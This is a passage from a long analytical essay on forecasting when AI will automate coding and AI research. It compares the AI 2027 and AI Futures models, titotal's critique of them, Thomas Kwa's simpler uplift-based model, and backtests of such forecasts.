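The published equation implies that algorithmic progress almost tripled in speed over the 30 months of progress before the start. The intended equation implies an increase of about 9%, which is within Jurkovic's range. Correcting the equation moved the median date for a superhuman coder back by nine months.

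Both versions use the same parameters, so this was a plain mistake and removing a parameter would not have fixed it. But the model's other parts made it harder to notice. The assumed doubling time of 4.5 months was shorter than the historical seven, so the constant-doubling version of the model, run backwards, should have matched the early AI systems poorly. The faulty equation slowed past progress enough to offset this, and the match looked decent. According to the AI Futures Project, nobody on the team had run the model backwards before publishing it, and doing so would have revealed the error. The test takes little work, and it matters more in a model with several interacting parts, because two errors can cancel and produce a good overall fit.

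### Benchmarks and gaps

Lifland gave more weight to the second method, which he and Jurkovic called benchmarks-and-gaps. It begins with RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks made by METR. The best score by an AI at the time was about 0.6, and the forecasters estimated when an AI system would reach 1.5, roughly the score of the best human given eight hours per task. They then listed what such a system would still lack and estimated how long each gap would take to close.

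Lifland and Jurkovic also asked professional forecasters at the firm FutureSearch for estimates. The table gives each median in months of progress at the 2024 pace.

| Gap after RE-Bench | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing month-long tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Handling large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without outside feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Managing several linked projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
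| Learning a company's specialised work | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Becoming fast and cheap enough | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything not on the list | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

Each estimate had a wide range. Lifland's 80% interval for working without outside feedback, which he got by multiplying several rough guesses, ran from 0.8 to 45 months. But splitting the problem into parts made it easier to see where forecasters disagreed. FutureSearch expected AI to need less time than Lifland did to manage month-long tasks, but three or four times as long as he did to handle codebases and work without outside feedback. A reader who knows how programmers work can judge those estimates more easily than a single date.

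The list itself may be incomplete. *comments on ai 2027* objects that forecasts of this kind have a poor record, because people misjudge what a job requires and discover new gaps after AI systems close the first ones. Lifland and Jurkovic allowed for undiscovered gaps in the last row before the total, but they had to guess their size too.

titotal's other major finding concerned the start of the method. The write-up showed an S-curve fitted to past RE-Bench scores, which predicted a score of 1.5 in 2026. The forecasters had to assume the curve's ceiling, and chose a score of about 2. They reported that moving it by 0.25 shifted the date by around half a year. titotal pointed out that with a ceiling of 1.4, AI systems would never reach 1.5.

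Titotal read the simulation's code and found that it used dates the forecasters had entered themselves, not the fitted curve. Lifland's 80% interval ran from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026. The write-up listed these dates, and titotal withdrew an earlier claim that it had left them out. Still, a reader who saw the fitted curve could easily think it produced the forecast. The AI Futures Project replied that the curve had informed the forecasters' judgement, and changed the wording to make this clear.

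Unlike the faulty equation, the RE-Bench stage was a problem of complexity. The simpler method began with a measured time horizon and a doubling time based on recent measurements. The second method began at a future date, so the forecasters had to guess when that date would be, what the time horizon and doubling time would be then, and how much AI would be speeding up research. Each guess added error, and the RE-Bench data added little information to offset it. The AI Futures Project largely agreed that this stage had no point, blamed time pressure, and left it out of its next model.

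### Fourteen parameters and 11 data points

titotal also objected to the number of parameters. A simplified version of the time-horizon method, using shortening doublings and the research speed-up, needs six: the starting horizon, the first doubling time, the rate at which doublings shorten, the required horizon, and the speed-up at the start and at the end. The full version adds the time to make the system cheap and fast, the delay before companies release their systems, and the pace of computing power, for a total of nine. The benchmarks-and-gaps method adds about five more, and Lifland's update of May 2025 added others. METR's trend had only 11 data points by titotal's count.

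This comparison is a little misleading if people take it as evidence of overfitting, because Lifland and Jurkovic set most of the 14 parameters by judgement rather than fitting them to the 11 measurements. It does show that the data could do little to correct those judgements. titotal warned that extra parameters set this way make it easy for forecasters to smuggle in the answer they want.

In its reply, the AI Futures Project agreed that a simpler model is better if all else is equal, but said it wanted to include any factor likely to have a substantial effect. If the forecasters left such a factor out, they would adjust the answer for it by intuition anyway, and readers can inspect a parameter more easily than an intuition. They also thought the model, despite its faults, was among the best available. Someone deciding whether to go to law school has to assume something about when AI might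 change legal work, even if they don't give a numerical estimate.

titotal preferred plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty and declined to offer another forecast. The AI Futures Project accepted that advice but added that such plans have to allow for AI arriving soon. Being better than the alternatives is a reason to consult a model, though it doesn't tell anyone how much to rely on it, and titotal's complaint was partly that the graphs made the forecast look better supported than it was.

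The corrections suggest which additions were worthwhile. The AI Futures Project paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. Fixing the problems they raised, along with a few smaller changes, moved Lifland's median in the time-horizon method from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

Nine of those 27 months came from the faulty speed-up equation. The largest change, about 13 months, came from making the model more complex so that it properly allowed for diminishing returns, the tendency for each advance to take more research effort than the last. This supports the team's argument for including important factors. But the same update added new schedules for the growth of computing power and research staff, neither of which changed that median. Letting the rate of shortening vary, instead of fixing it at 10%,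 added only a month.

One added cause made a large difference and several others made almost none. The forecasters could find this out only by adding each one and rerunning the model. Their next model kept diminishing returns and merged the two methods. It also starts its simulation in 2012, so anyone can compare its early years with what happened. In *q2 5 2026 timelines update uplift and revenue* (2026), the same team added a much simpler method, based on uplift and with three parameters, to predict when the automated coder will arrive.

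## A 33-parameter model and an eight-parameter version of it

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model covers the automation of coding, then of the rest of AI research, and then the growth that follows. Thomas Kwa found it very complex. His eight-parameter version of February 2026 also predicts when AI will automate AI research, but can't predict what happens afterwards.

### The three stages of the AI Futures Model

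*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the post that introduced the model, divides it into three stages, although the same equations run throughout.

In the first stage, AI takes over coding. The forecasters choose the time horizon at which AI could replace a company's whole coding staff, and use METR's trend to estimate how much effective compute that would take. They then set a curve for the share of coding tasks that AI can do at each lower level of effective compute, which must match their estimate of current coding uplift and reach 100% at the required level. As AI does more of the coding, researchers run more experiments and find better algorithms, which raises effective compute further. Adding coders helps less and less, because they get in each other's way and the company has limited computing power for experiments. In the model, having four times as many coders helps only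 as much as having the original coders work twice as fast.

In the second stage, AI takes over research judgement, which the team calls "research taste". This means choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. The model assumes that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher. AI's judgement improves with effective compute. At first AI replaces only the researchers with the worst judgement, which helps the company little, but the benefit grows as AI overtakes the rest.

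The third stage begins when AI can do all the research. The outcome then depends mainly on whether AI's judgement improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. If it does, AI research can double in speed repeatedly, with each doubling taking less time than the last. This happened in 38% of the simulations that used Eli Lifland's parameters. With his median parameters, each doubling would take 20% longer than the one before if better judgement were the only source of improvement.

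AI Futures reported that the new model predicts full automation of coding three to five years later than the AI 2027 model did. With Lifland's median parameters, the new model gave December 2031, while the older time-horizon method gave January 2027 if doubling times kept getting shorter and September 2028 if they didn't.

About two years of the five-year gap come from projecting a smaller speed-up from AI before it can do all the coding, partly because the team fixed the faulty equation and allowed for diminishing returns. Slower projected growth in computing power and staff added a year, and so did counting the computing power used for experiments. Updated parameters account for the last year, including 0.6 years because measured 80% horizons had grown more slowly than predicted. New data therefore moved the forecast much less than the team's changes to the model did.

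### The parameter that Kwa wanted to remove

Like the AI 2027 curve, the new model has a parameter, the "doubling difficulty growth factor", for how quickly doublings of the time horizon get shorter. It is 1 if every doubling takes the same amount of progress, and 0.9 if each takes 10% less than the one before. In his METR note, Kwa complained that this one parameter could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

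A simplified calculation shows why it matters so much. Lifland thought an automated coder would need an 80% time horizon of about 125 working years. Reaching that from half an hour takes about 19 doublings. In December, the team estimated that the first would take 5.5 months. The total is 8.7 years if the rest take just as long, and four years if each takes 0.9 times as long as the one before. The full model gives a wider gap, probably because it assumes that computing power and staff will grow more slowly in later years, which delays a late forecast further.

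Past measurements can't determine the factor well, as titotal's curves showed. Kwa also objected that nobody knows what a three-year horizon means, since an AI system might have to do a three-year project with as much feedback from a manager as a person would get, or with less. He left time horizons out and started from uplift, which he thought researchers could measure more directly.

### Kwa's two equations

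The first equation describes how algorithms improve:

dS/dt = R · S^(1 − β), where R = (L / (1 − f))^α · C^ζ

S is software efficiency, the gain from better algorithms, and dS/dt is how fast it grows. R is research output, L is human labour and C is computing power. f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can automate. People work only on the remaining tasks, so the labour available for each one is L / (1 − f). If AI automates half the tasks, people can put twice as much labour into each of the others, or 100 times as much if it automates 99%.

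The exponents α and ζ set how much research output rises with labour and with computing power. With α = 0.2, a hundredfold increase in labour raises output only 2.5 times. The exponent β sets how quickly further improvements get harder to find. Once software efficiency has risen tenfold, keeping up the same percentage growth takes twice as much research output if β is 0.3, and ten times as much if β is 1.

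The second equation describes how automation increases:

f = σ(v · (log(C · S) − log E_hac))

The function σ is the same logistic curve that METR fits to success rates. C · S is effective compute, E_hac is the effective compute at which AI can automate half of the tasks, and v is the speed of automation. Going from 50% to 73% automation requires multiplying effective compute by e^(1/v), which is 4.5 at the low end of Kwa's range for 1/v and 67 at the high end.

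| Parameter | Kwa's value or range |
|---|---|
| Growth of S in January 2026 | 5 times a year |
| f in January 2026 | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 1/v | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| β | 0.3 to 1 |
| α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| Labour's share, α / (α + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| L | doubles every year until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| C | grows 2.6 times a year until 2029, then 2 times a year in 2030, slowing to 1.25 times by 2058 |

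The range for f also determines E_hac. The table has eight rows, but the last two each contain several numbers about the future, so the count of eight makes the model look a little simpler than it is.

Kwa ran the simulation many times, drawing each uncertain parameter independently at random. The summary of his METR note gives a median date of late 2032 for 99% automation of AI research, while a later section gives mid-2032. The difference hardly matters, because Kwa spent only about 15 hours on the project and says he doesn't put much weight on the exact date.

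One can approximate Kwa's forecast by hand using log-odds, the logarithm of f / (1 − f), because the second equation is a straight line on that scale. Effective compute initially grows by a factor of 5 · 2.6 = 13 a year. With 1/v at 2.85, the middle of its range, the log-odds rise by log(13) / 2.85 = 0.90 a year. Going from 37.5% to 99% automation requires a rise of 5.1, which takes 5.7 years and gives a date in late 2031. Kwa's median is later, as expected if growth in computing power and software slows. The same calculation gives three years with 1/v at 1.5 and 8.4 years with 1/v at 4.2.

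### What the simpler model can't do

Kwa made his largest cut by treating research judgement as part of the same range of skills as coding. This removed about six parameters, but it means that the model can't predict how AI would develop after AI automates research. With Lifland's parameters, the AI Futures Model gave a 26% chance that superintelligence would arrive within a year of the automated coder and a 43% chance within three years. Kwa's model doesn't provide estimates like these, which someone would need to judge whether governments would have time to react after AI automates coding.

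But the estimate he gave up was weak. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures team with Lifland, wrote in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* that he trusted the model less on this question than on when the automated coder would arrive. He thought the next year would bring little evidence on the question, and that choosing how to model it was a bigger problem than choosing parameter values.

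Kwa also assumed that AI never automates 100% of research, so he had to use 99% in place of full automation. In the larger model, the curve for coding automation would level off at 105%, so it crosses 100% at a definite point. Kwa calls the 105% figure somewhat arbitrary.

Kwa also removed substitution between tasks. In the AI Futures Model, doing more of one coding task can make up slightly for doing less of another. Without that, the tasks AI can't do hold back all the others. He assumed that tasks AI can do never cause delays, so his model leaves out any shortage of computing power to run the AI workers.

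Leaving out full automation, substitution and doublings that get shorter tends to make the forecast later, and Kwa chose these assumptions to be conservative. Another simplification makes the forecast earlier. His equation multiplies labour by computing power, each raised to an exponent, so unlimited computing power would bring unlimited progress even with a fixed staff. The AI Futures Model has a ceiling on progress in that case. Kwa thought the choice made little difference, because the ratio of labour to computing power changes by a factor of only 10 to 100 over the period he modelled. Lifland replied that this didn't hold in the larger model, where AI can automate coding completely, but he accepted the simpler equation for Kwa's version.

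### Which parameters matter

In his sensitivity analysis, Kwa fixed one parameter at a time, drew the others at random, and recorded the median date of 99% automation. High values of β and 1/v delayed that date most. Even with β at 0.9, the median was 2034. The median passed 2036 only when 1/v was above 3.6, and at 3.6, going from 50% to 73% automation takes 37 times as much effective compute. The other parameters had modest effects, so the model's effective dimension is well below eight.

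Kwa expected readers to be surprised that labour's share of research output mattered so little. His explanation is that, in the model, labour grows quickly through automation and computing power grows quickly through investment, so shifting weight from one to the other changes little.

One reader of his post tested an assumption that the sensitivity analysis had held fixed. Economists who study automation often argue that progress depends on whichever input is scarcest, so the reader changed the first equation to allow for bottlenecks. In the most extreme version, research output equals the smaller of labour and computing power. The reader had expected the change to be crucial, but it moved the forecast date only about two years later.

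The same reader then set β so high that algorithms stopped improving, and the model still reached 99% automation by 2045. The first equation therefore affects the date, but even without it the model would reach almost full automation within about 20 years because of the growth in computing power and the automation curve, both of which Kwa assumed.

Kwa agreed that the shape of the automation curve was very important and asked for ideas on how to measure it. He had chosen a logistic curve because it is the simplest curve that stays between 0 and 1, and because it seemed plausible that each further step in AI ability would automate a constant fraction of the remaining work. He thought his real disagreement with the economists about bottlenecks was over whether AI research is much easier to automate than the rest of the economy.

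### Would uplift data narrow the range?

Lifland welcomed a model based on uplift but thought it gave an implausibly high probability that AI would automate 99% of AI research before 2040. Kwa said his overall view was less certain than the model's output. They disagreed mainly about Kwa's claim that rough estimates of uplift could give much narrower ranges than time horizons.

To defend the claim, Kwa started from a figure on the AI Futures website, which gave a coding uplift of 1.6 at the start of 2026. In his model, uplift is 1 / (1 − f), so an uplift of 1.6 means that AI can automate 37.5% of tasks. He assumed that the share had been at most 20% a year earlier. The change in log-odds is:

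log(0.375 / 0.625) − log(0.2 / 0.8) = −0.511 + 1.386 = 0.875

If the log-odds keep rising by 0.875 a year, AI reaches 95% automation in about four years and 99% in about six. Kwa argued that a pace like this was already evidence against dates as late as 2049.

Lifland asked where the 1.6 came from, and it turned out that the team had raised its estimate to 1.8 without updating the website. With 1.8, AI can automate 44% of tasks, the log-odds rise by 1.16 a year, and 99% automation is about four years away instead of six. The estimate for the start of 2025 matters even more. If AI could already automate 30% of tasks then (an uplift of 1.43 instead of 1.25), and uplift reached the original 1.6 a year later, 99% automation would be 15 years away. Studies of uplift would have to be very precise to distinguish these cases.

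These numbers support Lifland's view that there was too little evidence about current uplift, or about its trend, to narrow the range much. Kwa replied that the AI Futures Model had the same problem, since it also assumed a logistic curve for automation. He added that everyone needed better data. After talking it over, they agreed that uplift could plausibly be a better basis for forecasts than time horizons by the end of 2026, though they may have disagreed about how likely that was.

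Another reader objected that Kwa had presented the range from 2028 to 2049 as if its width were a fault in itself. If the future really is that uncertain, a good model should show it, and a model with a narrow range can make people overconfident. Kwa answered that he wanted to replace time horizons with something researchers could measure, so that they wouldn't have to guess how horizons relate to automation. The reader said the uncertain estimate should stay in until someone had done this.

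Kwa admitted that his range for uplift, 1.4 to 2.5, was an educated guess, but he also saw no real empirical basis for a required horizon of 125 years or for each doubling being 10% faster than the last. He argued that forecasters shouldn't artificially widen a model's range to match their overall uncertainty. When the two differ, he said, the difference probably comes from factors outside the model, and the forecaster has to decide whether they are worth including.

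The reader was right that removing the parameter didn't remove the uncertainty. Kwa's model avoids the question of whether time-horizon doublings get shorter, but he had to assume that automation follows a logistic curve, and he acknowledged that much of the remaining doubt was about that assumption. As with the irrigation models, fixing one curve narrows the range without showing that the curve is correct. His stronger argument is that uplift is easier to interpret and that people can collect data on it.

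### How the AI Futures team revised its model

In the spring, Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). After METR published its new tasks and measured more AI systems, the two forecasters shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. Kokotajlo was also impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 and cut his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one year. At a constant four-month doubling time, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

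In August the AI Futures Project accepted much of Kwa's criticism of time horizons. It said the method had huge weaknesses, because nobody knew what horizon an automated coder would need and people disagreed strongly about whether doubling times would get shorter. Kokotajlo had written in December that coding uplift would be a much better trend to extend if the data existed. The team now gave uplift the most weight, alongside time horizons and AI companies' revenue, but kept the rest of the large model.

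It also published a simple version with three parameters, which assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

U = 1 + (U₀ − 1) · 2^(t/D)

U₀ is the current coding uplift, D is the time U − 1 takes to double, and the automated coder arrives when U reaches a chosen level. Kokotajlo's central estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required level of 20. Going from 2 to 20 takes log₂(19/1) = 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in about May 2028.

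The required level matters much less here than it did with time horizons. Using the full model's 32 instead of 20 would add less than four months. Raising the required time horizon from one year to 125 years would add seven doublings, or 28 months at four months each.

Current uplift is harder to estimate. A METR study found values between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic employees surveyed in April reported an average of 4. Starting from an uplift of 1.04 instead of 2 would move the date from May 2028 to about April 2030.

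The estimate of D also depends on surveys at Anthropic. Reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which would mean a doubling time of two months. But the comparison is unreliable because the first figure was a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the second was a geometric mean from a later survey. The team adjusted the doubling time to 3.5 months because the latest AI system was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend, and Kokotajlo chose a longer one partly out of respect for colleagues who expected slower growth.

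Forecasts based on time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave similar dates for the automated coder, and Kokotajlo took this as a reason to be somewhat more confident. The agreement is some evidence for those dates, since the three methods use different data. But all three feed into the same larger model, and the same people chose the parameters. The team said it had tried not to look at the results while choosing the parameters, although Lifland had already seen those of the simple uplift model. It acknowledged that its members might have been biased towards their existing views.

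The August update also added to the model the time a company needs to train a new AI system before it can benefit from better algorithms. This lowered the model's probability of very fast growth after the automated coder. The team clarified that its dates assume AI develops as fast as technically possible, with no deliberate slowdown.

A commenter on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) pointed out that Kokotajlo and Lifland still disagreed by about as much as before, even though Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top experts at nearly everything was less than two and a half years away. Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning. The AI Futures Project had said earlier that, apart from the parameters, the biggest difference between them was probably their intuitions about how quickly coding agents would improve. Both were using the same model, and its many parameters made their disagreement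 easier to describe but did not resolve it.

### Kwa's estimate from lines of code

Kwa went on to look for evidence about uplift that didn't depend on asking people how much faster they worked. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026) used this to estimate researcher uplift, meaning how many times faster all of a researcher's work would have to go without AI to achieve the same results. If researchers used to spend a share s of their time coding, and AI helps only with that part, a standard economic model gives:

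researcher uplift = 8^s

With s at one half, the answer is 2.83. Kwa then added a parameter k for how well code can substitute for other research work, such as planning experiments. The lower k is, the less extra code helps without more of that other work.

| k | Coding speed-up per hour | Time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 times | 50% | 2.83 |
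| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

The result barely changes with k, even though different values of k imply very different working days. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers spend less time on it, so AI must have sped up coding enormously for output to rise eightfold. Kwa found that the effect of k nearly cancels when output has risen by a factor close to e², or 7.4, so the result's insensitivity to k is partly a coincidence. The result depends far more on the share of time spent coding, which he fixed at one half despite substantial uncertainty. Changing that share to 0.4 or 0.6 gives a result of 2.3 or 3.5.

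The estimate also assumes that new code is as valuable as old code. When Kwa assumed instead that AI speeds up routine code more than important code, uplift fell to between 2.33 and 2.66. AI also tends to write more lines for the same job. In a METR experiment from early 2025, developers' code was somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as long when they could use AI. With a middle value of 1.83, Kwa's estimate falls to about 2.

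His central estimate was 2.5, and he thought the true figure was probably above 2. Some of his colleagues disagreed. Nate Rush argued that if the code was 1.5 times as long as it needed to be and about half of it was nearly worthless, useful output had risen only about 2.5 times. The simple formula converts that to an uplift of 1.6.

If Kwa is right, AI may be automating research faster than the central values in his February model implied. Those values had AI automating a little under half of research tasks by the second quarter of 2026. An uplift of 2.5 corresponds to 60% automation if 1 / (1 − f) is the right conversion. But that formula treats AI as extra workers, while the new estimate is of how fast each researcher works, and multiplying speed usually adds more than multiplying the number of workers by the same amount. Under the AI Futures rule that quadrupling the number of workers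 is equivalent to doubling their speed, an uplift of 2.5 would correspond to 84% automation, above all of Kwa's February ranges for that date.

Anthropic said in April that AI was still well short of doubling the overall pace of its progress. Kwa thinks this is consistent with his estimate, because progress also depends on computing power. He used a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in which overall speed is labour speed raised to the power 0.55, multiplied by computing power raised to the power 0.45. If computing power is fixed, doubling the overall speed takes an uplift of 3.5 in labour speed.

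Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the requirement at about 5, and at about 8 in the AI Futures Model. If each relationship is a simple power law, the same uplift of 2.5 makes overall progress about 1.7, 1.5 or 1.4 times as fast. Forecasters would therefore still disagree about how much AI is speeding up its own development even if they could measure uplift exactly.

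## Testing models against results they were not fitted to

Kwa and the AI Futures Project chose different equations for the same process, and neither had much data to show which was better. Forecasters can sometimes learn more from past data by running a backtest, in which they give a model only the data up to a past date and compare its forecasts with what happened next.

### How to run a backtest

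The forecaster picks a cutoff date, fits the model to earlier data only, forecasts the later results and scores the errors. They then score a naive forecast, such as "no change", the same way. An error of 10% is good if the naive forecast was off by 50%, but poor if it was off by 5%.

Suppose the cutoff is late February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out with a 50% time horizon of about 60 minutes. The task is to forecast the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which came out nine months later. METR estimated that horizon at 320 minutes.

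| Method | Forecast | Error in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 60 minutes | 2.4 too low |
| Long-run trend, doubling every 207 days | 150 minutes | 1.1 too low |
| Pace since GPT-4o, doubling every 80 days | 640 minutes | 1.0 too high |

Both trends beat the naive forecast, but they missed by about the same amount in opposite directions, so this one result can't rank them. METR's first interval for Opus 4.5 ran from under two hours to over 20 hours, which included both forecasts. A forecaster can get more results by moving the cutoff forward and repeating the test.

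This example also breaks a rule of strict backtesting, which is to use only the figures that people had at the time. The 60 minutes and the 80-day doubling time come from tasks that METR introduced in January 2026, so nobody could have used them in February 2025.

### The Rosetta Stone test

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, backtested a straight line on a much broader measure of ability. They put 179 AI systems and 38 benchmarks on one scale, using this equation:

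score = σ(α · (C − D))

C is the AI system's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores rise with capability. Two systems that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared through other systems whose benchmarks overlap with theirs. Epoch's Capabilities Index uses the same method with different units. On the paper's scale, the best systems improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

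For the backtest, Ho and colleagues extended the trend as it stood at the start of September 2024. They report that it slightly underestimated progress over the next year. Adding sparse data from before 2023, when growth was slower, lowered the estimated long-run growth rate to 0.42 units a year and made the forecast underestimate progress by more.

A slight error on this scale can be a large one in hours of work. Ho and colleagues estimate that capability grew by 0.352 units a year before April 2024 and 0.689 afterwards. Someone who started at the right level in September 2024 but used the earlier rate would be 0.34 units too low a year later. The paper's formula for converting capability into time horizons turns that into a factor of about 3.5. (The line in the actual test was probably steeper, because it included the months from April to September.)

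Ho and colleagues chose the cutoff to be as unfavourable as possible to a straight-line forecast. OpenAI released its first reasoning systems just afterwards, and every system that later advanced the frontier was a reasoning system. The test therefore shows how a straight line performs at a known turning point, but provides little evidence of how it performs in an ordinary year.

### How later events leak in

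Suppose a modeller repeats this test today with a line that bends in April 2024. They fit both slopes using only data from before September 2024, and the forecast improves. But they already know from 2025 results that the bend was real and lasted, while a forecaster in September 2024 would have had about five months of faster growth to go on. Knowledge of later results can therefore influence the choice of functional form even when the parameters are fitted only to earlier data.

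That forecaster would also have had good reason to doubt the bend. Ho and colleagues tested their method for detecting accelerations on artificial data in which growth never changed. The method raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the data.

A modeller can reduce the leak from later results by testing a rule for choosing curves instead of a single curve. For example, the rule might be to add a bend only when the corrected Akaike criterion favours it. The modeller would apply the rule afresh to the data available at each cutoff. They could still choose a rule because they already know it predicts the later results well.

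The data can also leak information about the results a model is tested on. Seventeen of the benchmarks used to compute the Rosetta Stone scores came out after September 2024, so a strict test would require recomputing the scores without them.

Researchers who test AI systems as forecasters have the same problem, since a system may have read about the outcome in training. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) describes a test that asks questions as of a past date and limits the system's searches to material published before it. The researchers can generate new questions about events after a system's training data ends. A human modeller who remembers 2025 can't be tested on that year in the same way, so publishing forecasts in advance is the only complete protection against hindsight.

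### One step or two

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) used backtests to compare models of different complexity. The one-step methods used a two-parameter S-curve to predict benchmark scores directly from release date or training compute. The two-step methods used a straight line to predict a general measure of ability and then an S-curve to convert that measure into a benchmark score, with four parameters in total.

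They tried two general measures. One was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two AI answers. The other was a combined score that captures as much of the variation across benchmarks as possible.

The researchers divided 38 AI systems into four groups by release date. They tested each method on the second, third and fourth groups, each time after fitting it to all the earlier groups. The table gives the typical error, in percentage points, for frontier systems.

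| General measure | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None (one step) | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Combined score | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The extra step reduced the error in three of the four cases and raised it sharply in the fourth. Its two parameters were fitted to more data than most added parameters are, because Pimpale and colleagues fitted the S-curve to all the AI systems. Only the straight line was fitted to just the few systems at the frontier.

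These differences are uncertain because there were few frontier systems to test on. Some test periods were as short as two months, and the paper acknowledges that it has little evidence about longer forecasts. As in the example with 13 measurements, a short test can make a complex model look more reliable than it is.

For their real forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues used release date and Elo ratings, which were available for nearly all frontier systems. They predicted that the best AI agents would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, in January 2026. The best score at the end of 2025 was 81%, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). The forecast was therefore six points too high, or about three months of progress on the forecast curve. A forecast of no change from 62%, the best public result that Pimpale and colleagues cite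 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, would have been 19 points too low.

The paper had warned that its forecasts might be too low because they left out the gains from reasoning, but its forecast for this benchmark was too high. A second forecast, of 54%, was for agents with a simple setup, so the 81% result doesn't test it.

Other forecasts in the paper would be hard to prove wrong. For example, its forecast for when AI would match experts on the research tasks in RE-Bench was around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033.

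### Grading AI 2027

The AI 2027 scenario made numerical predictions about 2025, and its authors graded them in February 2026. They expressed each result as a pace, where 1 means reality moved as fast as the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, the scenario predicted that a leading AI company would be valued at $500 billion in June 2025, about two months after publication. OpenAI reached that valuation about six months after publication, roughly a third of the predicted pace. Its revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

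Overall, the AI Futures Project put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, but this figure depends on the averaging method. Averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, while the individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The team preferred categories because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. Using these figures to adjust the forecast gives noticeably different dates. In the scenario, AI automates coding in early 2027, about 21 months after publication. At 58% of the predicted pace it would take 36 months, and at 84% it would take 25.

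The grade for time horizons depends on which curve counts as the prediction. METR's 80% horizons grew at 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the original graph, which contained an error. They grew at 1.04 times the pace of a curve the team later chose from the same timelines model, a central one among those that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027. A model with many uncertain parameters can produce curves that match many outcomes, so a grade is more convincing when forecasters say in advance which curve they will be judged on.

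Some predictions also did worse than a naive forecast of no change. The scenario had SWE-bench Verified scores rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. That is a miss of 10.5 points, compared with 2.5 for the naive forecast.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project revised its estimate of progress to between 70% and 90% of the predicted pace, and used 75% as its working figure. Progress may have sped up, but the team had also stopped grading some older predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had been inaccurate. Its grade for uplift was low partly because it had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began.

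The AI Futures Project judged most of the scenario's descriptions of 2025 to be on pace, but these are easier to grade generously. One reader objected that the scenario had predicted "frequently" updated AI systems without saying how often. In August the team said that a later prediction of a Chinese national effort to consolidate AI projects had apparently not come true. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting bodies be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. The AI Futures Project is independent of the AI companies, but it graded its own predictions.

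These grades are weak evidence about whether the scenario's models were too complex. The predictions came from several models and a good deal of judgement, and nobody had published forecasts from a simple model for the same 15 quantities. A rough comparison is possible for time horizons, where by May 2026 the AI 2027 curve had done no better than a constant four-month doubling time. Grading a model's inputs separately can be more informative, as it was for Bio Anchors, which forecast spending well and algorithmic progress badly.

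### Experts who expected too little

AI 2027 mostly predicted faster AI progress than occurred, but a large panel of experts has underestimated it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a survey from November and December 2025. The panel included AI scientists, economists and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting events). The institute asked them what the best AI system would score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

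A reader pointed out that this set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2's score of 33% meant it had solved five. At the time of the survey, the best systems had each solved one. If the 15 problems are a random sample of similar ones, GPT-5.2's score has a standard error of about 12 percentage points, so the 19-point miss could be partly luck. However, the institute had found in an earlier study that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three other benchmarks, which makes a general tendency to underestimate it more likely.

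The survey doesn't show whether simpler models would have helped. A panellist could have reached 14% by ignoring a trend, or by starting from one and then adding too many reasons for delay. The institute collects written explanations and plans to identify its most accurate forecasters. If it also recorded how panellists made each forecast, it could compare those who extended trends with those who reasoned about causes.

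### What nobody can test yet

Kwa wrote in his METR note that he would like to backtest his eight-parameter model, but that this probably wasn't feasible because AI had automated very little research before 2025.

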